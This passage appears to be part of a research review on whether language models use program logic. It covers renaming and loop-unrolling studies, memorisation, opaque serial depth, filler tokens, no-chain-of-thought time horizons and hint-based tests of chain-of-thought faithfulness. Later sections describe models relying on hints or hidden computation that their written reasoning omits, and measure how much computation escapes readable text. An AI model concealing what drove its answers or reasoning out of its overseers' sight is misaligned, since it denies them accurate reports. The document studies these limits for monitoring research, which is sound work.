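GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had explained the original programs almost perfectly, yet they had some of the largest drops, of up to 70 points. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that current models "do not yet exhibit stable, semantically grounded reasoning".

The figures for unrolling look suspicious, however, because all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, although those original scores ranged from 33% to 100%. The same edit is unlikely to ruin about the same share of correct answers for a small open model and for GPT-5.2. A simpler explanation is that many programs have no loop that can be unrolled and that the scores count those programs as failures. The paper doesn't report how many programs each edit fits. If unrolling worked on only about 30% of them, no model could have scored above about 30%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini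 3 would have been nearly perfect on the programs that were unrolled.

The pattern is the same on CRUXEval, where every model keeps 25 to 32% of its original score after unrolling. The other structural edits probably have the same problem to a lesser degree, because not every program contains a comparison or an "else" branch. The 70-point drop is therefore weak evidence of fragility, and we would need separate evidence to show that models have internal difficulty with unrolled loops.

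Renaming variables should avoid this problem, since nearly every program has at least one. Renaming raised the scores of all seven open models on both benchmarks. Part of that rise may come from the method, which produced up to two edited versions of each program. If a correct answer on either version counted as a success, the models had an extra chance. Gemini 3 was the only model whose score fell after renaming.

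### The same models with opposite results

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on CRUXEval. They replaced all the names in each program with common names from popular Python projects, which were unlikely to suit the program. The two studies disagree about which model is fragile:

| Model and study | Original | Renamed |
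|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2, Spiess and colleagues | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | 76.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Spiess and colleagues | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Even on the original programs, the studies' scores differ by 13 and 22 points, so the set-up evidently has a large effect. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked for explanations and limited each problem to five minutes, while Spiess and colleagues asked for only the answer and used the models' default settings. The studies may also have used different versions of Gemini 3.

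Another result in Spiess and colleagues is a reason not to attribute the whole of GPT-5.2's 23-point drop to renaming. When they kept the original programs and inputs but reworded the prompt to ask for attention to types and errors, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, about the same drop as after renaming. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the benchmark in a way that depends on the familiar prompt, or some unnoticed difference between the runs may have inflated the first score.

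The prompt mattered even more when the input made the program crash and the right answer was the name of the error. GPT-5.2 gave that answer in only 14.8% of cases with the original prompt, which asked for a plain value, and in 80.6% when the prompt mentioned errors and included an example. The model was probably following the original instructions too literally rather than misreading the program. The software around the model can matter too. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that robustness rankings can change when the same model runs inside a different agent.

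Gemini 3 Pro's results are harder to explain by dependence on surface form. It scored 95.8% after structural edits that included loop conversion, whereas Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported 29.1% for Gemini 3 after loop conversion on the same benchmark. This gap also supports the suspicion that their structural scores include programs the edits didn't fit. Both models date from late 2025, so today's best models may do better.

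### Four ways to take away the names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues replaced the names in code with neutral placeholders such as `var1`, strings of near-identical characters, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, or names that suggest the wrong behaviour. In their first experiment, removing the names lowered accuracy at predicting outputs from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench.

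Output prediction dropped more on LiveCodeBench than on ClassEval, and the loss of meaningful names alone does not explain this. Names in ClassEval are descriptive, with a median length of about eight characters, compared with about two in LiveCodeBench, so losing their meaning should have caused a larger drop on ClassEval. It did when the task was to summarise code. GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes in ClassEval fell from 87.3 to 58.7, while its summarisation score on LiveCodeBench fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

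A comparison of the four schemes provides a clue. These are the average drops in output prediction across the four models in the main experiment, calculated from the published scores:

| New names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholders | 4 points | 7 points |
| Near-identical strings | 9 points | 14 points |
| Terms from unrelated fields | 2 points | 9 points |
| Misleading names | 4 points | 3 points |

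Near-identical names caused the largest drop, although they are no less informative than neutral placeholders. Much of that drop probably comes from mixing up variables, since even a model that follows the program's logic could confuse two names that differ by one character. The experiment used only 37 programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

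### People use names too

A lower score after renaming shows that the names contributed to the original score, but the model may also have used the code's logic. Human programmers rely on names too, and one who slows down on badly named code may still understand it.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared models with 50 computer science undergraduates who had predicted the outputs of the same short functions in an earlier study. Here are the results for the students and the two most accurate models:

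| Group or model | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Least experienced students | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

The models handled meaningless names about as well as the students did. Misleading names lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 12 points, but the students' overall accuracy by only 2 or 3. The rise among the most experienced students may be due to chance, since they were only part of a group of 50. Accuracy also doesn't reflect any extra time the students may have needed. Still, the results suggest that these models can manage without helpful names but give too much weight to misleading ones.

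The kind of error a model makes after an edit is more informative than how far its accuracy drops. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated ones. They then asked models to choose between a correct description of the code and a description of the program the names came from. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with both the original names and neutral placeholders, but 76.1% of the time with the borrowed names. Llama 3 70B also lost no accuracy with placeholders, but fell from 98.6% to 73.3% with borrowed names.

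The wrong names therefore misled these models about a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, the models chose correctly even though most of the names pointed to the wrong description, so they must have used something else in the code. That could have included the names of outside functions, which Shen and colleagues left unchanged. The researchers also asked for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in code where nearby operations already determined the answer. Changing the variable's name then changed accuracy by at most about 3 points, and sometimes raised it.

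*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a model error that matches a function's misleading parameter names. The JavaScript function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, which a reader would expect from the names if the maximum were excluded. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

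Gemma could evidently do the arithmetic, because it almost always got the range right once the names gave no hint. With the original names, it seems to have inferred the range from them without checking it against the formula. Karvonen and colleagues found this case with a system that searches for unexpected behaviour, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Rong and colleagues tried to restore the accuracy that models lose on disguised code. They used ordinary program analysis to find the parts of a program that depend on the input and affect the output. As the model generated its response, they adjusted its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, to favour those parts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on classifying statements about a program's output as true or false. On one benchmark, renaming cut its accuracy from 76.5% to 40.2%, and the adjustment raised it to 78.3%.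 On another, renaming cut it from 83.1% to 74.5%, and the adjustment raised it to 85.5%.

This recovery suggests that the model could still use the logic after it lost the names. But 40.2% is lower than random guessing would achieve on true-or-false questions, so malformed answers or a bias towards one answer may explain some of the drop. Rong and colleagues don't report results for the same adjustment on the original programs. The adjustment may help the model with any code, which would explain why accuracy ended up above its starting point.

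Misleading names can affect newer models too. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructing readable programs from deliberately obscured code. The model kept names that were wrong but plausible. Because a program with bad names can still run correctly, this is evidence that the model relied on the names, but not that it got the logic wrong.

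### Memorised programs and known targets

Memorised benchmarks make drops in accuracy after behaviour-preserving edits harder to interpret. If a model has memorised the outputs of the original programs, its score on them overstates how well it can work out what code does. Edits that disguise the programs may then lower the score to what the model can achieve without memorisation, and researchers may mistake this drop for fragile reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Qwen3-Coder all came out after LiveCodeBench and may have been trained on it. Memorisation can also make a model look too robust, because a model that still recognises an edited program can give the memorised output, which is still correct.

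Remembered answers are easier to spot when the correct answer changes. When Le and colleagues gave models new inputs on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o returned the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times when near-identical strings replaced the names, and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These counts are small, but they suggest that familiar names help trigger recall. This could also explain some of the drop on LiveCodeBench, where the names carry little meaning.

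Spiess and colleagues ran a larger test with ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval programs. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 99.4% of the inputs and got every answer right for 97.2% of the programs. Memory of the published outputs can't explain that result. GPT-5.2 was right on 79.6% of the inputs and got every answer right for 56.1% of the programs. If its errors had been spread randomly across all the inputs, it would have got every answer right for only about 10% of the programs. It seems to have handled some programs reliably and others badly, so its errors would be worth investigating program by program.

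New inputs are a good way to test whether a model memorized the answers, but they are weaker evidence that it uses the code's logic. For an accurately named function like `sum_even`, a model that relies on the name will give the right answer for any list of numbers. To detect this, researchers have to change what the function does without changing its name.

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote programs in a small version of C and gave models a formal set of rules for running them. They then changed the programs' behaviour by changing the rules, for example by making "+" mean subtraction. In another condition, they replaced the familiar symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings a model could learn only from the rules. The best models scored up to 90% under the normal rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with changed rules and more complex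 programs. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) describe similar errors in digital logic, where models used an operator's usual meaning after the prompt had redefined it.

Success on such a test is strong evidence that a model follows the supplied rules. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model has to suppress a meaning that is correct in almost all other code. A model could follow ordinary programs and still treat "+" as addition after being told it means subtraction. Thimmaiah and colleagues built their test to measure that kind of flexibility, so its results are weaker evidence about how models read normal code.

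Unrolling a loop makes the code longer, and renaming can make the variables harder to track, so even a model that follows the logic may make more mistakes after those edits. An ordinary edit that changes the program's behaviour avoids this problem. Changing `== 0` to `== 1` in `total` makes the function add odd numbers instead of even ones, but leaves it just as long, just as familiar and about as easy to run. Researchers can also work out in advance which answer each explanation predicts. Suppose a model has memorised that the original `total` returns 6 on [1, 2, 3, 4]. After the edit, it will answer 6 if it relies on memory, 10 if it relies on the function's name, and 4 if it follows the logic.

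Researchers call this test "flip to target" because the answer has to change to a value they predicted. It works best when there are many possible answers. If a function returns only True or False, any change of answer will hit the target, but if the target is a number such as 4, a model is unlikely to reach it by luck across dozens of programs. None of the experiments above combined such edits with behaviour-preserving edits to the same programs. Doing so would give much better evidence of causal use than measuring again how far accuracy falls after renaming.

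## How much can a model work out about a program without writing it down?

Editing a program can show that a model's answer follows the program's logic, but not whether the model worked out the answer in its written reasoning or in its activations. If the model wrote nothing before answering, it must have run the program in its activations. How much it can run this way depends on both the program and the model.

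### Why layers limit the number of steps

Some programs are easier to run silently than they look, and others are harder. Here is one of the harder ones:

```python
def scramble(x, steps):
    for _ in range(steps):
        x = (x * x + 1) % 1009
    return x
```

The `% 1009` takes the remainder after dividing by 1009. Starting from 3, the value becomes 10, then 101, then 112, then 437, so `scramble(3, 4)` returns 437. Each value depends on the one before, and there is no obvious way to skip ahead.

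The earlier example, `total`, also has a loop, but a reader doesn't have to go through it in order. A model could check every number for evenness at the same time and then add the even ones in pairs. For 16 numbers, that takes one round of checking and four rounds of adding.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are much better suited to `total` than to `scramble`. Each layer works on all the tokens at once but can use only results from the layers below it. If one step of `scramble` takes at least one layer, a model with 60 layers can't complete more than 60 steps before it picks its next token, however long the prompt is. Writing down intermediate results removes this limit, because once the model has written "112", that number enters at the first layer and all the layers are available for the next step.

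Researchers use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain of dependent computation that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a precise way to measure it. The method treats the model as a circuit of tiny operations, each of which turns two 32-bit values into one, and finds the longest path that never passes through ordinary text. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

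$$D \approx L \left(4\lceil \log_2 h \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ is the length of each activation vector and $n$ is the number of tokens. The logarithms appear because a circuit can add up many numbers in pairs, as in the `total` example.

A model with 60 layers and vectors of length 8,192, reading a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps, or about 1%, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Each step is an operation as small as a single addition, and most of the steps go to sums inside the layers, so the model could not run anything like 5,160 lines of Python. The figure is an upper limit, and a model may use its layers far less efficiently than the limit allows.

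A model that reasons in text for an hour has the same opaque depth as one that answers at once, because every stretch of hidden computation ends in a readable token. Some design changes increase opaque depth. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers more than once. In an article explaining the technique, Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes through its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Other experimental designs feed activations rather than words from one reasoning step to the next. Their opaque depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps, so it can grow very large.

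### Filler tokens add room but not layers

Filler tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, but not more layers. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler. In 2024, researchers trained a model to use dots placed before its answer, but only on a narrow algorithmic task.

By December 2025, ordinary models could answer more accurately when given extra text that contained no reasoning, without special training. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to give immediate answers to 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them easy problems from middle-school contests. It got 45% right. When the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after each problem, it got 51% right, a difference too large to put down to chance ($p = 4 \times 10^{-7}$). Rows of dots, meaningless Latin and several repetitions of the problem worked about as well as counting. Repetition also helped Claude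 3 Opus, a model from 2024, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone measured it.

Memorization probably doesn't explain these scores. The experimenter first tried better-known collections of problems but rejected them because Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% right regardless of difficulty, which suggests it remembered the answers. On the replacement problems, its accuracy fell as the problems got harder.

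A reader of the results proposed a different explanation. Perhaps the filler, or the note in the prompt explaining it, gave the model the impression that a correct answer was expected, and the model simply responded to that cue. The experimenter tested this by changing the note and the filler separately:

| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, with a note that it gives extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
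| Filler, with no note | 50.4% |
| Filler, with a note calling it "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The original note, but no filler | 45.8% |

The wording made almost no difference, and promising filler without supplying it barely helped, so the filler tokens themselves must matter. Researchers have to look at the activations at the filler positions to find out whether the tokens help through extra computation or by shifting the model's attention.

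Filler doesn't help on every task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gained about 12 percentage points on competition mathematics when the prompt included a count to 500. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, a count to just 10 lowered its score by 14 points. To measure how much of a gain from code comes from the extra room to compute, an experimenter has to test filler on the same questions, because a figure from another task could easily have the wrong sign.

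The order of the prompt matters too, because a model can't use later tokens while it processes earlier ones. If the prompt shows `scramble` first and then gives the input 3, the model can't use the 3 while it processes the code. It has only the few tokens after the input in which to run the program. Putting the input first would let the model start work while it reads the code, and repeating the code after the input should have a similar effect. If a test with the input last shows no sign of silent execution, both changes are worth trying before concluding that the model can't do it.

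### Three minutes of human work

A broader measure is how hard a question can be before a model fails to answer it immediately. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and restrictions on answer format to stop the models from writing any reasoning first.

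For each question, they estimated how long a person would take with pen, paper and a calculator. They then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time $t$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which this probability is one half. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. Both figures are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of under a minute to about an hour for GPT-5.5's horizon and 167 to 691 days for the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times, but the doubling time changed little when the researchers used only questions with measured times.

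Their other measure uses a model's token counts instead of human times. They had OpenAI's o3-mini answer each question eight times with written reasoning and recorded the fewest tokens it needed for a correct answer. GPT-5.5, answering immediately, succeeded about half the time on questions where that minimum was about 1,500 tokens. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 carried out 1,500 tokens' worth of steps in its activations, because it may have used a shorter method or retrieved a fact that o3-mini had to work out.

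Earlier research on software tasks, with written reasoning allowed, found a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say accounts for most progress since GPT-4. They describe their result as a lower bound because being forced to answer briefly is unusual for a model trained to reason at length, and better prompts might improve its performance.

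### A jump in 2026

Ward and colleagues extended the trend and expected horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed the 7-minute mark within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that contamination might have inflated the result. Contamination would matter a great deal here because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need any intermediate steps.

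Researchers also ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks from the earlier study. The usual fit gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but they didn't trust it, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the collection had few long tasks to bring the curve down. When they added ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

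The assumption of zero is hard to defend, since Astra might well solve some tasks of that length. More seriously, one number doesn't describe the model well. The same fit that gave two and a half hours for a 50% chance of success gave only one minute for an 80% chance. The horizon also varied by benchmark. It was about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry restricts the others, and over two hours for a task in which the model monitors another AI's actions. A figure of 30 minutes is therefore weak evidence of whether Astra could have run a particular program silently.

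Subramani tested the number of dependent steps more directly, with questions made up for the purpose, which makes memorised answers unlikely. One of them asks for the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, the number of letters in that surname, and the chemical element with that atomic number. The model had to reply with the element alone. Other versions of the question put more steps in front of Belgrade:

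| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but for the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but for Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

With only 20 or 50 attempts per question, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the overall fall from 100% to 20% is too large for that. The last row is the most informative. Astra almost certainly knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, so its difficulty seems to be fitting one more step into the chain, as we would expect if its serial depth is limited. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three.

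The test also checks for hidden reasoning, as any experiment of this kind needs to. OpenAI's interface reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, and the count was zero in all 540 attempts by each model. Without this count, a model that ignored the instruction and reasoned out of sight would look like one that needs no written reasoning.

### Does more depth explain it?

It isn't clear what changed in Astra. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this would fit either a looped design or more ordinary layers, but still considers looping highly likely.

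If the chief scientist's figure is right, depth alone is a poor explanation for the improvement. A model with at most twice GPT-4's depth can answer questions many times harder than older models could, without writing out its reasoning. Depth also explains little of the improvement in open-source models, since Redwood Research finds that it has hardly grown in recent years. So older models probably could have done much more with the layers they had, and much of the improvement came from using layers better.

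Looping could help with that even without adding much depth. Suppose a model stores the name of Belgrade's airport in its early layers. If an ordinary transformer identifies Belgrade only in a late layer, it has already passed the layers where it could look up the airport. A looped transformer runs the early layers again, so it can look up the airport on the next pass. Subramani suggests this mechanism and finds it more convincing than the idea that Astra is just more intelligent, because even a more intelligent model needs some specific means of performing more steps.

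*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, after initial training. A result about how one model handles code may therefore not hold for its successor. For example, a program that was too long for GPT-5.6 Sol to run without writing out the steps may not be too long for Astra.

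### What this means for code

The coding results from the same collection of benchmarks show how much the picture depends on the task. Both models had to answer without writing any reasoning first:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Test-case prediction | 54% | 98% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 54% | 79% |
| Turning English into shell commands | 77% | 85% |

Test-case prediction seems most similar to output prediction, and it improved by far the most. These raw scores include lucky guesses, so GPT-5.5's 54% may overstate its real ability. Still, a score of 98% is strong evidence that a current model doesn't need to write out its working to answer questions about short pieces of code.

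The Codeforces result is weaker evidence of silent work because the model's answer is long, and each line it writes can serve as a step towards the next. The model may decide how to handle a special case only when it reaches that part of the program. To measure silent execution, an experimenter should ask for a short answer, such as the number that a function returns.

For longer programs, written reasoning still makes a large difference. On the shorter runs of real programs, GPT-5.6 Sol was about half as accurate with minimum reasoning as with high reasoning. Some of its correct answers at the minimum setting may have been easy to guess from the names or the form of the output. The provider's "minimum" label also doesn't guarantee that the model wrote no reasoning.

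A line-by-line trace helps because it turns one long problem into many short ones. To work out `scramble(3, 4)`, a model has to square a number, add 1 and take a remainder, four times over. Writing down every value lets it do these steps one at a time instead of all in a single pass. But errors build up over a trace. If a model gets each line right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 100-line trace without a mistake only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). For a program like `total`, where much of the work can happen in parallel, a direct answer may be as reliable as a trace.

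### Testing whether a gain needed written reasoning

The most direct test is to measure the gain again while making the model answer at once. Both scores have to come from this condition:

$$\text{silent gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with code, no-CoT}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without code, no-CoT}}$$

Suppose that code raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 70% when the model can reason in writing, and from 30% to 58% when it can't. The code adds 30 points with written reasoning and 28 without it, so almost none of the gain depends on written reasoning. Someone who compared only the two scores with code, 70% and 58%, might wrongly conclude that the model needs written reasoning to use the program. Removing the reasoning mostly made the questions harder in general, since accuracy without the code also fell by 10 points.

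If the gain vanishes, the model needed to write something, but what it wrote may not have mattered. Filler can separate these cases. In a third condition, the experimenter replaces the reasoning with about as many irrelevant tokens, both with and without the code. Here are three possible results for the same 30-point gain:

| Gain with written reasoning | Gain when answering at once | Gain with filler | Most likely reading |
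|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 28 points | 28 points | The gain did not need written reasoning |
| 30 points | 2 points | 25 points | The model needed more room, but not the words |
| 30 points | 2 points | 3 points | The model needed what the reasoning contained |

The bottom row is the hardest to establish because a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program. For example, it may start an explanation and reach the length limit before answering. The competition mathematics experiment reduced this risk by showing the model ten solved examples in the required format before each problem.

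A gain that survives may still come from names or memory, which take very few steps to use, so the experimenter also has to test behaviour-changing edits, such as the even and odd versions of `total`, while the model answers at once. With programs like `scramble`, the experimenter can also raise the number of steps from 1 to 20 while hardly changing the text. A model that runs the loop in its activations should do well at first, then fail when there are more steps than it can fit into one pass, much as Astra did with the Danube questions. With written reasoning, the same model should stay accurate for many more steps. A model that relies on the function's name should not show this pattern, because "scramble" is equally unhelpful for every number of steps.

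Even a clean result shows only what the model can do when it has to answer immediately. When it is allowed to write first, the same model may work through the loop in writing and take its answer from there, even if it could have done without this step.

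## If the reasoning never mentions the code, was the code unused?

Suppose a model answers 6 for `total` on [1, 2, 3, 4], and its visible reasoning is just "2 + 4 = 6". The reasoning doesn't mention the function, the loop or the test for even numbers, but the model may still have used all three. To judge what an omission means, we need to know how often models mention material they definitely used, which researchers have measured with hints.

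### How a hint experiment works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows what is now the usual procedure with multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves from B to D.
4. Count how often the reasoning in the remaining cases acknowledges the cue.

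The result is an acknowledgement rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint and whose reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{answers that moved to the hint}}$$

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

Step 3 makes the experiment informative because it provides evidence of use that doesn't depend on the reasoning. It is a flip-to-target test, but a fairly weak one, since a model that changes its answer at random among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) shows how much this can matter when the hint gives the right answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions twice without a hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run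 had included a hint, the experiment would have counted those 16 as undisclosed hint use.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The features changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint in a similar test of reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an account of that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

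### Newer rates depend on the judge

Young tested 12 models with published parameters on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged by model from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, so the higher rates in Young's study don't show that models have become much more open. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model.

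The measured faithfulness rate depends heavily on the judge. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports three rates for the same 10,276 cases: 74.4% from a search for telltale phrases, 82.6% from the same search followed by a panel of language models, and 69.7% from Claude Sonnet 4. The gap was much wider for the professor hint, with 97.3% from the search and panel but 53.9% from Claude.

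The search counted any phrase like "the professor believes", while Claude looked for evidence that the answer depended on the hint. A model might write "the professor says D, but let me check" and then argue for D. This reasoning mentions the hint but presents the conclusion as independent of it. Reasoning about code can be ambiguous in the same way, because a model can mention `total` and then answer without saying whether it got the answer from the loop.

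### How much an omission should change a reader's mind

An acknowledgement rate makes it possible to estimate the strength of the evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that the model used a source, as judged before reading the reasoning, and let $a$ be the acknowledgement rate. If a model never mentions a source that it didn't use, then

$$\Pr(\text{used} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)}$$

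Here are the results for a reader who starts at 50%:

| Acknowledgement rate | Where it comes from | Chance the model used the source, given no mention |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's study | 43% |
| 39% | DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's study | 38% |
| 74.8% | DeepSeek-R1, Young | 20% |
| 89.9% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Young | 9% |

At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, leaving the code out of the reasoning is almost no evidence that the model didn't use it. Models also mention sources they don't use, so a missing mention is even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

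The conclusion also depends on how confident the reader was beforehand. If behaviour-changing edits have already made the reader 95% sure that the model used the program, an omission lowers this to 93% at an acknowledgement rate of 25%, but to 66% at a rate of 89.9%. Drawing conclusions from an omission therefore requires an acknowledgement rate for the particular model, ideally measured on code.

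### Why the rate for code may be lower

A model has some reason to comment on a planted hint, because such hints are unusual and often improper. Code in a prompt is usually there to help, so the model has less reason to mention it. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds for programs, the rates above are much too high for ordinary coding questions.

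How the code reaches the model may matter too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences. In one scenario, the user's political views could influence an answer about whether a county board should resettle Afghan refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

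Gema and colleagues then looked at answers that matched the preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower with tool results than with user messages. It was also lower with raw material than with summaries.

A coding agent often reads a program under both of the less favourable conditions, since it opens the file with a tool and has to work out what the code does. But preferences are quite different from code. Each question also had only two sides, so some answers must have matched the preference by coincidence, and in those cases the model had no decision to report. If the models paid less attention to tool results, a larger share of the matches with tool results would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

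Asking the model to name its sources does not reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because they more often followed preferences from the user's message without saying so.

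Someone who sees only the final answer has even less information. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), hint-related words appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of 10,506 hint-following cases, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 visible answers. The counts for reasoning are probably too high, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words. Even so, the visible answers left out most of what the reasoning contained.

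### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include everything relevant, so they would count an unmentioned hint as a failure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues instead that the omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete, and that what it does include could still reflect the computation accurately. A model's computation is spread over many layers and token positions, so a few sentences have to leave out most of it.

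If a model omits a hint because it is compressing its explanation, some of its other responses should mention the hint. To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question, kept the ones that followed the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention it. With the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% at $k = 16$ for Google's small Gemma 3 4B model but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, the chance hardly rose for any of the three.

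A model could reach the 90% figure while omitting the hint from about seven in eight responses. If it mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 independent responses mentions it is $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat curves for the other hints count against an explanation based on chance, but a mention rate near zero would also produce a flat curve.

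Their judge also had low precision. They report that only 36% of the responses it flagged really mentioned the hint. False alarms accumulate as the number of responses grows, so they may have raised the curve. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on responses with no hint-related words and got the same results, but they don't report doing this for the test discussed here.

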